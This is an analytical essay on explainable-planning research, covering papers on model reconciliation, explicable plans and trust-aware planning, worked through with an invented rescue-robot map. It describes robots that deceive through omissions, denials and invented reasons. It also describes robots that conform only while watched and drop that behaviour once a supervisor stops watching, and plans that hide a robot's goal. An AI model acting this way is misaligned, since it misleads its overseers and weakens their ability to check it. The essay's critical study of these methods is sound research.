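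The answers can shorten an explanation in two ways, and the test treats them differently. If the robot learns that the person already knows something, it can safely leave that out, because hearing it again wouldn't change their choice. The robot can also say less if it learns that the person has a false belief that happens to make the plan look good, but then the person keeps that belief.

Suppose the robot on the invented map doesn't know whether the supervisor has seen the gap. It must mention all three piles if she has, but only two if she hasn't. It asks which walls she thinks are standing, and she says all of them. The robot then tells her about only the north and south piles. If she finds the gap later, the omission costs 3, just as it did without the question. But the robot now knows from her answer that she is mistaken, which makes its silence harder to excuse. Chakraborti and Kambhampati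 call this use of dialogue "worrisome", though they add that it satisfies all the usual properties of a good explanation.

The search for questions can also favour those that may let the robot finish quickly. Each question has two possible answers, which can lead to conversations of different lengths. The 2021 method scores a question by adding the length of the shorter conversation to γ times the length of the longer one. If γ is 0, only the shorter conversation counts, so the robot picks the question that could lead to the shortest conversation. The experiments used a γ of 0.4.

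The method does not account for what a person can learn from the question. When the robot in the damaged building asks its commander whether she is "aware that" a path has collapsed, it also tells her about the collapse, but the method would record only whether she already knew. On the invented map, asking "Are you aware that the east wall has collapsed?" would give the supervisor the fact that defeats the two-pile explanation.

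Asking questions also rarely shortened the whole conversation in the experiments. Sreedharan and colleagues compared the conversations with a single explanation that covers everything the person might believe. Asking questions shortened the explanation in 17 of the 30 test problems and left its length unchanged in the other 13. But counting the questions, the conversation was longer than the single explanation in 19 problems and shorter in only four. A program answered the questions from a simulated mental model, so the results don't show how much effort answering would take a person. They do give a designer who wants short conversations little reason to exploit gaps in people's knowledge. The robot could use the same questions to find out that the supervisor is wrong about the wall, and then tell her about the gap and the rubble behind it.

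### Isn't every explanation selective?

The usual defence of these omissions, which both Chakraborti and Kambhampati and the 2021 paper mention, is that human explanations are selective too.

This is a good reason not to demand complete explanations. A damaged building may differ from its blueprint in hundreds of ways, and the supervisor needs to hear about only a few. The test allows the robot to leave out the rest because they wouldn't change what she does. People also leave things out, but that doesn't make every omission harmless. Human explainers can consider more than the question. A colleague who knew that the supervisor was about to send a medic would probably mention the east pile, even if she had asked only about the robot's route. In the minimal search, a fact is relevant only if it is needed to justify one plan.

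A better defence is that the explanation hasn't made the supervisor any worse off. If the robot had said nothing, she would have sent the medic along the north corridor, which also costs 12. This is correct for the map above, but it depends on the costs of the routes. Suppose the east pile is larger, so that the gap costs 15. The minimal explanation is still the north and south piles. A supervisor who sees the gap but gets no explanation chooses the north corridor, which costs 12. The minimal explanation makes her worse off because it leads her to choose the gap instead.

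"There's rubble here and here" also suggests that there isn't any elsewhere on the way to the pool. Someone who hears it may take less care to check the gap. The planning models can't represent this effect, because they treat a pile the person hasn't heard about as absent both before and after the explanation. They record the supervisor's false belief, but not how confident she is in it.

The robot's designers need not have intended any of this. Chakraborti and Kambhampati remark that someone has to program the deceptive behaviour they discuss, except for omissions made to keep explanations short. A system built only to be truthful and brief will leave out the east pile.

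### What "lie of omission" means

Researchers have used "lie of omission" and similar phrases for quite different things.

| Source | What the agent does | Does it say anything false? |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and Kambhampati | denies something that is in its own model | yes |
| Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021 paper | asks what the person doesn't know so that it can explain less | no |
| Sreedharan and colleagues, book, first use | relies on the person's false beliefs to simplify a minimal explanation | no |
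| Sreedharan and colleagues, book, second use | removes facts from the mental model | yes |

The supervisor knows about the north and south piles and has just seen the gap, so the detour no longer looks best to her. The robot could make it look best again with a single true update, by telling her about the east pile, or a single false one, by telling her that she is mistaken and the east wall is still standing. If she believes the false update, it removes the gap from her model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission because it takes something out of the mental model instead of adding something invented. In their account, the opportunity for such a lie arises when the person knows enough for the minimal explanation but not enough for the monotonic one. The supervisor is in this position once she has seen the gap.

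In ordinary English, telling her that the wall is standing is a lie. It is clearer to call it a denial and to keep "omission" for cases where the robot says nothing about a fact. Sreedharan and colleagues make the same distinction in the book's discussion of lying. They restrict "lies" to cases where the agent communicates information it knows to be false, which a minimal explanation doesn't do.

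## The pool robot that gives a false reason

Chakraborti and Kambhampati retell the pool story with a robot that is free to lie. Dave again asks why it isn't taking the direct path from the engine room to the pool, and the robot has three possible replies. It can say that there is no door between the two and the map seems to be wrong. It can say that rubble is blocking the door. Or it can tell him to flee because there is a Wumpus in the area, a monster from a puzzle used in AI courses.

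In fact the door exists, nothing is blocking it, and there is no Wumpus. But Dave believes each reply, and each makes the robot's plan look best to him with only one update, while the true explanation needs two.

### Changing the target

The ordinary search has the agent's model Mᴿ as its target, so every update to the mental model Mᴴ is true. The lies come from searches with other targets.

| What the robot says | Target of the search | What the search may do to the mental model |
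|---|---|---|
| There is no door | the empty model, ∅ | remove statements |
| Rubble is blocking the door | any model in a set 𝓜 | also add statements in familiar terms |
| There is a Wumpus | any model in an extended 𝓜 | also add new kinds of fact or action |

Although the target is empty, the search stops as soon as the robot's plan is best, and removing one door is enough. Sometimes no denial works, as would happen if the robot's best route went through a gap that isn't on Dave's blueprint. The robot could deny every door in the building and Dave still wouldn't see how it could get to the pool.

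Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that whether a lie counts as a denial or an invention can depend on how the programmer wrote the model. If the model contains the statement "the door is open", the robot removes it. If the model lists only obstacles, the robot has to add one, though Dave could hear the same sentence in both cases.

Their definition of 𝓜 rules out the robot's false claim about rubble, because they build 𝓜 from subsets of Γ(Mᴿ) and Γ(Mᴴ), the statements that make up the two models, and neither model contains rubble at the door. Anything the robot could add to the mental model from these sets is already in its own model and therefore true, so it could lie only by denial. For the robot to say that rubble is blocking the door, 𝓜 has to include every statement that can be formed from the known facts and actions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the search this way in their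 book, and note that it remains finite if the robot can't introduce new facts or actions.

The robot has to invent the Wumpus. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing a method from storytelling software, which uses a database of word meanings to find actions similar or opposite to those in a model. The book suggests using large language models. These methods are meant to produce lies that people will believe, but the test of success doesn't measure whether a lie is believable, so an explanation that cites a Wumpus passes as easily as one that cites a blocked door.

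The last step removes the agent's model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's persuasion process, ⟨Mᴴ, π⟩, takes a mental model Mᴴ and a plan π and produces a model M′ in which π is optimal. The plan no longer has to be optimal, or even good, in the agent's model.

Suppose a robot on the numerical map ignores the detour, which costs 9, and tours the whole building at a cost of 30. If it told the supervisor every true fact, she would see that the detour was better. Under the persuasion process, it can instead say falsely that all the other routes are flooded. The definition of persuasion doesn't require a lie, so a true explanation would also count. But because the robot can find some story for almost any plan, the supervisor's acceptance is no longer evidence that the plan is good.

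### One false update in place of two true ones

Suppose the north and south corridors on that map both start behind one door. To justify the detour truthfully, the robot has to mention the north pile and the south pile. It could instead say, "The door to both short routes is shut." This rules out both corridors at once, and the detour again looks best.

Later the supervisor has to send someone to a supply room just behind the door, which can be reached without passing either pile. Going through the door costs 2, and the only other way in, from the far side of the building, costs 10.

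| What the robot says | Updates | True cost of the medic's route to the pool | True cost of the route to the supply room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Rubble in the north and south corridors | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| The door is shut | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The lie does no harm while the supervisor only wants to reach the pool, and she even chooses the right route for the medic. On the next errand, the lie leaves her 8 worse off, and she would have done better with no explanation.

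The lie is also easy to expose. Both it and the true explanation fail if she finds the gap in the east wall, but the lie also fails if anyone walks through the door. The corridors then seem to cost 4 and 5 again, and the robot must either explain the rubble or tell another lie.

### Is the truth easier to compute?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati claim that telling the truth is computationally much easier than thinking of lies, even for people. They compare the number of models the robot might have to search. With the truth restriction, this is 2 to the power |Γ(Mᴿ) Δ Γ(Mᴴ)|, where the exponent is the number of differences between the two models. Without it, they put the number at 2 to the power (|Γ(Mᴿ)| + |Γ(Mᴴ)|), where the exponent is the sum of the models' sizes.

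On the map, the models differ in four facts. Suppose they also share 46, so that the robot's model has 49 statements and the supervisor's has 47. The truthful robot then has 2⁴ = 16 models to search, and the lying robot has 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The larger figure counts the 46 shared statements twice, but counting them once still gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

The paper also calls denials "the easiest to compute", because the search for them has a target. This can only mean that denials are easier to compute than other lies. An empty target differs from the supervisor's model in all 47 of her statements, so the search for a denial covers 2⁴⁷ models, while the search for the true explanation covers only 16.

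But the size of the space doesn't reliably predict how long the search takes, because a search that tries the shortest sets first stops when it finds one that works. To find the truth, it tries the empty set, four single updates and up to six pairs, for at most 11 models. To find the lie about the door, it tries the empty set and up to 47 single denials. The door could be the first denial it tries or the last, so on this map the truth is usually easier to find, though not by much.

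When the true explanation is long, however, a lie is far easier to find. If the models differ in 20 facts and the shortest true explanation needs ten of them, the search has to rule out 431,910 smaller sets before it tries any set of ten. Finding a single denial that works still takes at most one test for each statement in the mental model, plus one for the empty set. This is also when a robot designed to keep its explanations short has the most reason to lie.

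For the claim about people, Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote Mark Haddon's novel *The Curious Incident of the Dog in the Night-Time*. Its narrator observes that only one thing happened at a particular time and place, while an infinite number of things didn't. That is hard for anyone who has to consider them all, but a liar needs only one that works and is likely to find more that do when there are more to choose from.

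A better argument for the truth is that lies make later explanations harder. The two true updates reduce the differences between the models from four to two, so the search for the next explanation covers 2² = 4 sets of updates. The lie increases the differences to five, so the search covers 2⁵ = 32. Sreedharan and colleagues say only that telling the truth "might be" easier, which is about as much as the comparison supports.

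### Can a planner lie?

The workshop paper's closest thing to a definition of lying comes from the same passage in Haddon, where a lie is saying that something happened when it didn't. By that definition, a robot lies whenever a broken sensor leads it to report something that didn't happen. Wagner, in *Lies and deception*, a chapter about robots that use falsehood socially, cites a common definition that requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, add the usual condition that the falsehood is intentional, and doubt that either belief or intention clearly applies to most current AI systems.

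Attributing beliefs to a planner is less of a problem than attributing them to the language models they mainly have in mind. They suggest that a system's beliefs should predict what it does when it acts competently and correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. The agent's model meets both conditions. For example, a robot that tells the supervisor the door is shut will still go through the doorway if she sends it to the supply room, because its model represents the door as open.

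It is harder to establish whether the robot intends to deceive. The search looks for the fewest updates that make the plan look best, and it doesn't favor false statements over true ones. The robot does need the supervisor to believe the statement, though, and some philosophers think that a liar must intend to be believed. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, call that condition hotly disputed and propose a classification that doesn't depend on it. Their categories depend on what the speaker believes and whether the speaker has an ulterior motive, meaning a goal that overrides the ordinary goal of saying only what one believes. A speaker with such a motive is lying if they believe the opposite of what they say, bullshitting (the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term) if they neither know nor care whether it is true, and paltering if they mislead with a true statement.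 A car dealer palters, for example, by praising the wheels to distract the buyer from the engine.

The pool robot's false statement falls between lying and bullshitting. The robot as a whole has the information that the statement is false, because its model represents the door as open, but the persuasion process that chose the statement can't check it against that model. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company's spokesperson sincerely says something that her colleagues know to be false. They think we might say that the company has lied even though she hasn't. It seems right to say the same of the robot, since its designers could have connected the persuasion process to the model.

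Requiring an ulterior motive also makes it harder to say whether the robot's false reason is deception. Bridewell and Isaac, in the blog post *Reasoning About Deceit*, list several norms that ordinarily govern speech, including being truthful, polite, relevant and brief. These can conflict, and "deception proper" occurs only when some other goal outranks them. Under this account, a robot that says the door is shut in order to hide a bad plan is deceiving the supervisor. A robot that says so only to be brief may not be, because brevity is one of the norms, even though the journey to the supply room costs 10 in both cases.

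Evans and colleagues define lying by an AI system without referring to belief or intention. They call a false statement a lie if a strong selection process chose it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. One sign of this is that the statement would change if the speaker's interests changed, but not if the facts did. The robot says the door is shut, whether or not it is, as long as saying so gets its plan accepted. But "the speaker's benefit" again fits the robot with a bad plan better than the one trying to save its supervisor time.

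Their proposed standard doesn't rely on this definition and instead prohibits "negligent falsehoods", statements that the system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Applying it here only requires checking the door and what the robot knew about it. This is a better test for the supervisor, because she has to plan the next errand whatever the robot's motive was.

The standard is also stricter than the truth restriction in the original searches. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. The restriction guarantees only honesty, because the agent's model may be wrong. It would even allow a robot to change its own model so that the door is represented as shut, and then say that the door is shut. The robot would usually be worse off for doing this, because it would then avoid the door on its own errands,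 unless it could change the model back after speaking.

However, the standard would not catch the robot that leaves out the east pile, because it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but consider this too vague to enforce at first. They suggest that users ask a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. That could help a supervisor who has reason to be suspicious.

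### The case for robots that deceive

Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a 2017 essay in which the philosopher Isaac and the computer scientist Bridewell argue that robots need to be able to deceive. The two explained their argument in an interview with Gizmodo. Isaac uses "deception" without moral judgement for any act intended to misdirect someone or give them a false belief. He says much of it is friendly, such as praising a colleague's haircut, and a robot that works closely with people will have to take part. He also imagines a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. The robot could send him the wrong way if it can lie, but otherwise it can at best stay silent.

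The murderer example is a good argument against an absolute ban on lying, but it does little to justify the pool robot's false reason, because the robot is talking to a colleague with the same aims. The haircut example doesn't do much to justify it either, because hardly anyone makes plans based on a compliment, while Dave may well plan his next move around what the robot tells him.

Bridewell's best example, the "Scotty Principle", is closer to planning. The principle, named after the engineer in *Star Trek*, is to multiply the expected time for a complex task by three. This makes the speaker look good if the work finishes early, and it protects a supervisor from making plans that a small delay would upset. But it only works if the supervisor uses the estimate as a deadline. Suppose the robot truthfully reports the north and south piles but reports the detour's cost as 27, three times its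 true cost of 9. A supervisor comparing routes for the medic will then choose a corridor that costs 12 over the detour.

Bridewell also objects to describing deception as putting false beliefs into people's heads, because listeners weigh what they hear before accepting it. Weighing a claim gives them some protection when they can check it, but Dave asked the robot because he couldn't check for himself.

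Sreedharan and colleagues give two more specific uses for lies in a team. In "belief shaping", the system persuades a teammate to do what the system predicts will work out best. A white lie is a simpler but partly untrue justification for an optimal plan, used when the full explanation would take too long. The lie about the door is a white lie in this sense.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati reply that people and AI systems are likely to deal with each other many times, and that lies are hard to justify in such a relationship without some way to quantify trust. Repetition matters even if we ignore trust. Suppose the supervisor loses 0.5 by listening to one update, so the lie about the door saves 0.5. If each later errand has a one in 50 chance of being to the supply room, the expected loss from the lie is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 per errand. The lie is worthwhile if there is only one later errand, but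 over ten errands the expected loss is 1.6 if nobody discovers that the door is open.

If someone discovers that the reason was false, the supervisor may stop believing the robot even when it tells the truth. A warning about rubble in the corridors would be useless, and the medic's journey would have a cost of 12 when it could have been 9. How often this would happen is the kind of quantity that Chakraborti and Kambhampati say is missing. They want anyone who deploys these techniques to show real gains over a long series of interactions.

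Sreedharan and colleagues add that the robot may be wrong about what is best, because of a faulty sensor or a recent change. They also note that people may forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie that goes wrong. Lying also makes such mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a crew has cleared the north corridor since the robot last looked. If the robot says there is rubble there, a supervisor who has heard from the crew can correct it and send the medic that way at a cost of 4. If the robot says the door is shut, she has no reason to mention the rubble, and the medic takes the detour.

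## The robot that does what is expected and explains nothing

A robot can avoid objections without saying anything by doing what the person expects. On the numerical map, the supervisor thinks the north corridor is the best way to the pool, at a cost of 4. If she is following the robot as a dot on her screen and sees it go up the north corridor, she has no reason to object, even though rubble raises the cost of that route to 12 and the detour has a cost of 9. The robot has told her nothing false, but she still doesn't know about the rubble, and she has now seen a robot reach the pool that way.

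### Explicable plans

A plan is explicable if it is close to one the person expects. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues have the robot look for the plan π that minimises

C(π, Mᴿ) + f(*d*),

where *d* is the distance between π and the nearest plan the person expects, and f is any function that increases with *d*. The distance can be the difference in the plans' costs. It can also depend on their actions, as 1 minus the number of actions the plans share divided by the number that appear in either. The Fetch's plan and its user's plan share three actions out of four, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

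The robot needs its own model as well as the mental model, because the plan the user expects may be impossible. For example, the Fetch can't drive with its arm out, even if its user expects it to.

In another version of the method, the robot needs no mental model. People label each action in some sample plans with the subtask it seems to serve, and a program learns to predict these labels. The robot then avoids actions that would get no label. For example, the Fetch's user probably wouldn't give tucking the arm a label. The robot can match people's expectations without representing the beliefs behind them, so it can't identify which of those beliefs are false.

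### Explain or conform?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the planner choose a plan and its explanation together. They have in mind robots for which talking is expensive, such as a rover on Mars with little bandwidth. The plan must be optimal in the mental model after the explanation. Among the pairs that satisfy this, the planner minimises

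|ℰ| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ)).

Here |ℰ| is the number of updates in the explanation, and the bracket is the plan's extra cost over the robot's best plan. The designer sets the weight α. The main options on the numerical map are as follows.

| What the robot does | Updates | Extra cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour and reports the north and south piles | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes the north corridor and says nothing | 0 | 3 | 3α |
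| Takes the south corridor and reports the north pile | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3α |

Reporting one pile is never worthwhile, because it only moves the robot from one blocked corridor to the other. The robot stays silent if 3α < 2, or α < 2/3, which means it treats each update as worse than 1.5 units of travel.

With a weight of zero, the planner ignores the extra cost and looks only for the shortest explanation, but the robot may still have to explain something. The Fetch can't carry out the plan its user expects, so it would have to say at least that driving needs a tucked arm. At the other extreme, Chakraborti and colleagues state that a weight equal to the number of differences between the models guarantees the robot's best plan. This holds if every worse plan costs at least 1 more. If the detour cost only 0.25 less than the corridor, then with four differences the total for silence would be 4 ×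 0.25 = 1, and the robot would still conform.

The formula includes only the robot's journey. If the supervisor then sends a medic, she chooses the north corridor, at a cost of 12. The explanation would have led her to choose the detour, at a cost of 9. By the earlier test, the omission misleads her, and it raises the medic's cost by 3. If the designer gives the medic's extra cost the same weight as the robot's, silence is better only when 6α < 2, that is, when α is below one third.

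The case for explaining is also stronger when the trip is repeated. The supervisor has to hear about the two piles only once, but a robot that conforms instead has to follow a worse plan on every trip. Over *n* trips, silence is better only if 3*n*α < 2. For ten trips, α would have to be below 1/15.

### How much conformity costs

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their planner on simulated tasks before trying it on people. In one task, a Mars rover has had an upgrade and can carry all its samples at once. A Martian who has been spying on it doesn't know this, and also thinks it has to collect and report samples before it takes a photo. Once in position, the rover needs only one action, but the Martian expects six. With a weight of zero, the rover carries out all six. At a weight of about one, the planner began to choose the rover's own best plan and the shortest explanation for it. In this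 task and a bartending task, planning took between one and 45 seconds when the models had two differences, but up to 93 minutes when they had ten.

In the experiment with people, 27 participants acted as the commander of a search robot. Each saw 12 maps and had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best one. They won 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for getting an explanation. On average, the plans differed as follows.

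| Plan | Updates in the explanation | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 |

Doing what was expected nearly tripled the cost. If a single map had these values, the formula would select explaining nothing for weights below 0.13, the compromise for weights between 0.13 and 0.5, and a full explanation for weights above 0.5.

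Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable. They asked roughly equally often for the compromise and for the robot's best plan, which makes sense because both looked wrong on their map. But they still asked roughly a third of the time when the plan was the best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the game, which encouraged caution. They had warned participants of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, although no plan was impossible. They add that people aren't perfect planners and may not recognise the best plan even in their own model.

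These figures are approximate at best. The paper reports at least 382 plans, but 27 participants with 12 maps each would have seen only 324. The participants also didn't have to plan anything with the map afterwards, so the experiment can't show what harm their uncorrected beliefs would have done.

Some participants asked for explanations far more often than others, and the researchers suggest learning the weight from each person's behaviour. This could go wrong for someone who rarely asks, because the robot would conclude that they don't want explanations and conform more to their expectations, which would give them even less reason to ask.

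### Actions that inform the observer

So far, neither the robot nor the supervisor has learned anything from her watching it. If she had a camera on the robot instead of a dot on a screen, she would see it climb over the north pile. The south corridor would then look better to her, and staying silent would no longer keep the robot's route in line with what she expects.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) lets the planner take such effects into account. A solution is a set of true updates and a plan that works in both the agent's model and the updated mental model. The robot can deliver an update by speaking or through an ordinary action. If it opens a door that the commander thought was locked, she can see that it was unlocked without being told.

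The method turns this into an ordinary planning problem, in which beliefs are extra facts:

1. For every fact *p*, add a fact B(*p*), meaning that the observer believes *p*.
2. For every difference between the models, add a switch that records whether the observer has learned about it.
3. Allow an action only if it is possible in the agent's model and the observer also thinks it is possible.
4. Add an explanatory action for each switch, with its own cost.
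5. Where an action reveals something, make it change the observer's beliefs as well as the world.

For example, suppose a robot can move along a path only if the path is clear, but the observer thinks the robot can drive through debris. Until the robot mentions that it needs a clear path, it doesn't matter whether the observer believes the path is clear. After that, the move will look impossible unless the observer also believes the path is clear. One explanation can therefore create the need for another, as happened with the Fetch's torso.

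These steps ensure only that the observer thinks the plan will work. The observer may still know of a better one. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore have the planner check, when it reaches the goal, that the plan is also the best one in the observer's updated mental model.

Epistemic planning covers beliefs as well as physical facts, and no algorithm can solve every problem in its most general form. The method avoids this difficulty by restricting the problem. All communication is public. The robot considers what the observer believes about the task, but not what the observer believes about the robot's beliefs, or any further layers of belief about belief. The observer holds every fact to be either true or false, and the robot knows all the observer's beliefs. Under these restrictions, finding a plan that works in both models is no harder in the worst case than ordinary planning. However,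 the method cannot handle a supervisor who is unsure whether a wall is standing, or a robot that is wrong about what she believes.

In a rescue example, the cost assigned to explanatory actions changes the robot's plan. Most actions have a cost of 10. When each explanatory action has a cost of 1, the robot takes its best route and tells the commander that one path is clear and another is blocked. When each has a cost of 100, it takes a longer route through a door that she thinks is locked. Opening the door shows her that it is unlocked, so the robot only has to tell her about the blocked path. The researchers then replaced the requirement that the plan be best in her model with a penalty. The robot took the same route through the door and told her nothing, so she would go on believing that the blocked path was clear.

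The method also avoids a fault in the earlier search, which considered only one optimal plan for each mental model it tried and so could miss a better combination of plan and explanation. It solved 39 of 75 test problems, while an approximate version of the earlier search solved 22.

### The expected route to a different goal

A person can also expect the right plan for the wrong reasons. Suppose the supervisor already knows about the north and south piles, so the detour looks best to her. She believes the robot is going to photograph the pool, but its task is to read a pressure gauge on the pool wall. Both tasks have the same best route. The dot on her screen moves as she expects, and she waits for a photo that the robot won't take. When she finds out, she has to send it back, at a cost of 9. If she had known, she could have asked it to take the photo while it was there.

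No choice of α prevents this. The robot's plan looks best to her, so the explanation has length zero. The robot is also taking its own best route, so the extra cost is zero. The total is therefore zero for any α, and minimizing it doesn't require the robot to correct her.

Sreedharan and colleagues use a separate term, *legible*, for a plan that reduces the observer's uncertainty about which model the robot is using, including which goal it has. For example, a robot crossing an open floor with three possible destinations can turn early towards its actual destination. But the photo and the gauge are in the same place, so no route would show which task the robot was doing, and it would have to tell the observer.

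A robot can use the same ambiguity to hide its goal. The book describes plans chosen so that what an adversary observes is consistent with at least *k* goals. If the robot also chooses its decoy goals at random, even an adversary who can rerun the planning program has at most a 1/*k* chance of identifying the true goal. The gauge-reading robot isn't trying to hide anything, but the supervisor learns no more from its route than from one chosen to fit both goals.

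### Doing the task again

When a robot repeats a task, people may get used to behaviour that surprised them at first. Sreedharan and colleagues model this as a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the person stops minding after each repetition. If this chance is one in five, the total surprise over any number of repetitions averages at most 1/0.2 = 5 times the initial surprise. The person can stop minding without having learned why the robot behaves as it does.

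Repeated tasks can also justify changing the surroundings. In the book's example, customers expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, which it can't do. The restaurant could put up barriers so that customers expect the route the robot actually takes, though they might still think it could fit between the tables. On the numerical map, a crew could clear the north pile, which would make the supervisor's belief about that corridor true. If clearing it cost 20, the robot would make that up in four trips, because each trip would cost 4 instead of 9.

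### Conforming until the person stops watching

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) treats conformity as a way for the robot to build trust that it can benefit from later. In the paper's model, the supervisor's trust has several levels, and the more she trusts the robot, the less likely she is to watch it. Before each task, the robot chooses between a plan she will find explicable and its own best plan, with a compromise as a possible third choice.

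An explicable plan, one the human supervisor expects, raises her trust by one level, up to the maximum. An unexpected plan also raises it if she isn't watching, because she sees only that the robot finished the job. If she is watching, her trust may stay the same or fall, and she may stop the robot before it reaches the goal. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost over all future tasks, giving later tasks less weight.

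To apply the model to the numerical map, assume that an unexpected plan always lowers trust by one level if the supervisor sees it, and that being stopped has a total cost of 20. The chances of being watched are estimates from the researchers' experiment.

| Trust level | Chance that she watches | Expected cost of the detour | Cost of the north corridor | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.721 | 16.9 | 12 | North corridor |
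| 2 | 0.638 | 16.0 | 12 | North corridor |
| 3 | 0.523 | 14.8 | 12 | North corridor |
| 4 (highest) | 0.233 | 11.6 | 12 | Detour |

At the highest level, for instance, the detour costs 0.767 × 9 + 0.233 × 20 ≈ 11.6. The table covers one trip at a time, but the choices stay the same when the robot also counts the effect on later trips. The robot does what is expected for three trips and then takes its own best route, at the risk of being observed.

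Zahedi and colleagues find similar policies. In a version of the Mars rover task, the robot conforms at the lowest three levels and follows its best plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest level, the expected cost is about 179, compared with 416 for a robot that always conforms. In an office task, the robot conforms at two of the four levels under most settings they tried.

They tested the office policy on 79 people. Of these, 24 supervised the trust-aware robot, 18 supervised a robot that always conformed, 17 one that always followed its best plan, and 20 one that chose at random. In each of ten rounds, participants either watched the robot or earned extra points by labelling images, then filled in a trust questionnaire.

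By the last round, average trust (from 0 to 1) was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always followed its best plan. Total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always conformed.

That twentyfold difference depends heavily on one map. The robot's task changed with the participant's trust, and on the map for the highest trust level, the expected plan had a cost of 500 while the best plan had a cost of 19. On the other three maps, the expected plan's cost was only 2, 6 or 9 higher than the best plan's. The paper's test statistic for the difference, t = 9.63, also seems too high. Given the reported spread and group sizes, it should be below 4, which would still be significant.

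For the trust results, the researchers excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, since those people had seen too little of its behaviour. But the policy depends on people ceasing to watch, so it may have worked best for the people who were excluded. The comparison of trust in the trust-aware robot and the always-conforming one seems to have included only 28 of the 42 people in those groups. It found no significant difference in how trust grew, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

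Nobody measured what the participants believed about the map after ten rounds, and the model wouldn't predict it because it tracks only the supervisor's level of trust. It treats a plan she already expected and a plan she accepts after an explanation as equally good ways to raise that trust. Zahedi and colleagues leave open whether people care about the difference.

Whether the robot explains itself greatly affects what the supervisor knows. If it reports the north and south piles before the first trip, it can take the detour at a cost of 9 on every trip, whether or not she is watching. The model can't produce this solution because it treats tasks as independent and doesn't carry an explanation over from one to the next. Under the silent policy, she sees the robot use the north corridor three times and then stops looking. By then her trust is at its highest, but she still thinks that corridor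 costs 4.

The policy also assumes that the robot's model is correct. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, and suggest adding a large penalty for failures while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't build more trust than it deserves. The supervisor would then watch more often. But if the robot conforms whenever she watches, she sees only plans that fit her beliefs, so she has little chance to notice an error in the robot's model or in hers.

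## Experiments on how people give and take explanations

All these methods depend on the prediction that listeners will add each statement to what they already believe, leave their other beliefs unchanged, and judge the plan by the result. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and two colleagues tried the methods on people in a search-and-rescue study, released as a preprint in 2018 and published in 2019. It shares its main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, with the 2017 paper on the algorithms. Participants gave explanations in the first half of the study, and the 27 commanders who judged explicable plans took part in the second.

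### People as explainers

Participants played a robot inside a damaged building. They saw the true map, with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's faulty map that showed rubble in different places. They had to annotate the teammate's map until it showed that the plan would work and that no other plan was better. Each person did this for 12 plans. Twelve people had no other instructions, and another ten also had to use as little information as possible. The researchers excluded five more who had misunderstood the task.

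The researchers then compared the annotations with what the algorithms would have produced. The group with no other instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps, as a model patch does, although the researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. Most of the other group's explanations were minimal.

The researchers suggest that people gave full lists because the lists were fairly short and had no time limit. Even so, the result weakens the defence that people give minimal explanations anyway, because these participants left things out mainly when somebody had made brevity a goal. On the numerical map with four routes to the pool, someone who marks every difference tells the supervisor about the east pile, whether or not it matters to the robot's plan.

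The researchers showed participants how to annotate a map and asked them to do it, so the study can't show that people would naturally explain a plan by listing differences. More participants agreed that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many wrote extra comments. Some worked out the costs of the alternatives, a step that model reconciliation leaves to the listener.

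Some explanations left out facts that the teammate could work out alone. For example, if the robot has already driven through a corridor that the teammate thought was blocked, the teammate can infer that it was passable. Leaving this out saves words, but the teammate may wrongly conclude that there was never any rubble, when in fact the robot climbed over it.

### People as listeners

In the second half, participants judged whether a robot's plan was the best one. On at least six of the 12 maps, the plan was the robot's own best. If a participant asked for an explanation of such a plan, the program picked one of three kinds at random: a minimal explanation, a model patch, or a version of the plan patch that showed why the plan would work and why one expected alternative wouldn't. The program showed the explanation as changes to the participant's map.

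Participants who asked for an explanation usually drew the conclusion it supported. After a minimal explanation or a model patch, the supported conclusion was that the plan was the best one. On five of the maps (four, according to another passage), the plan patch left a route that still looked better, so the expected answer was that the plan would work but wasn't the best. Most participants' answers matched this too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* concludes that people can tell complete explanations from incomplete ones.

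The results for complete explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because the right answer was always "best", so someone who trusted the robot without understanding the explanation would have done just as well. The plan patch is a better test on the maps where trusting the robot gives the wrong answer, but few people can have seen it. If a third of the 27 participants were due to get a plan patch on a given map, and 60% of them asked for an explanation, only about five people saw it.

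These people concluded that the robot could have done better, even though its plan was the best one. The explanation contained only true statements but left out a fact that ruled out a better-looking route. The analysis counts this as a success because their conclusion was correct for the updated map, which was all they had learned.

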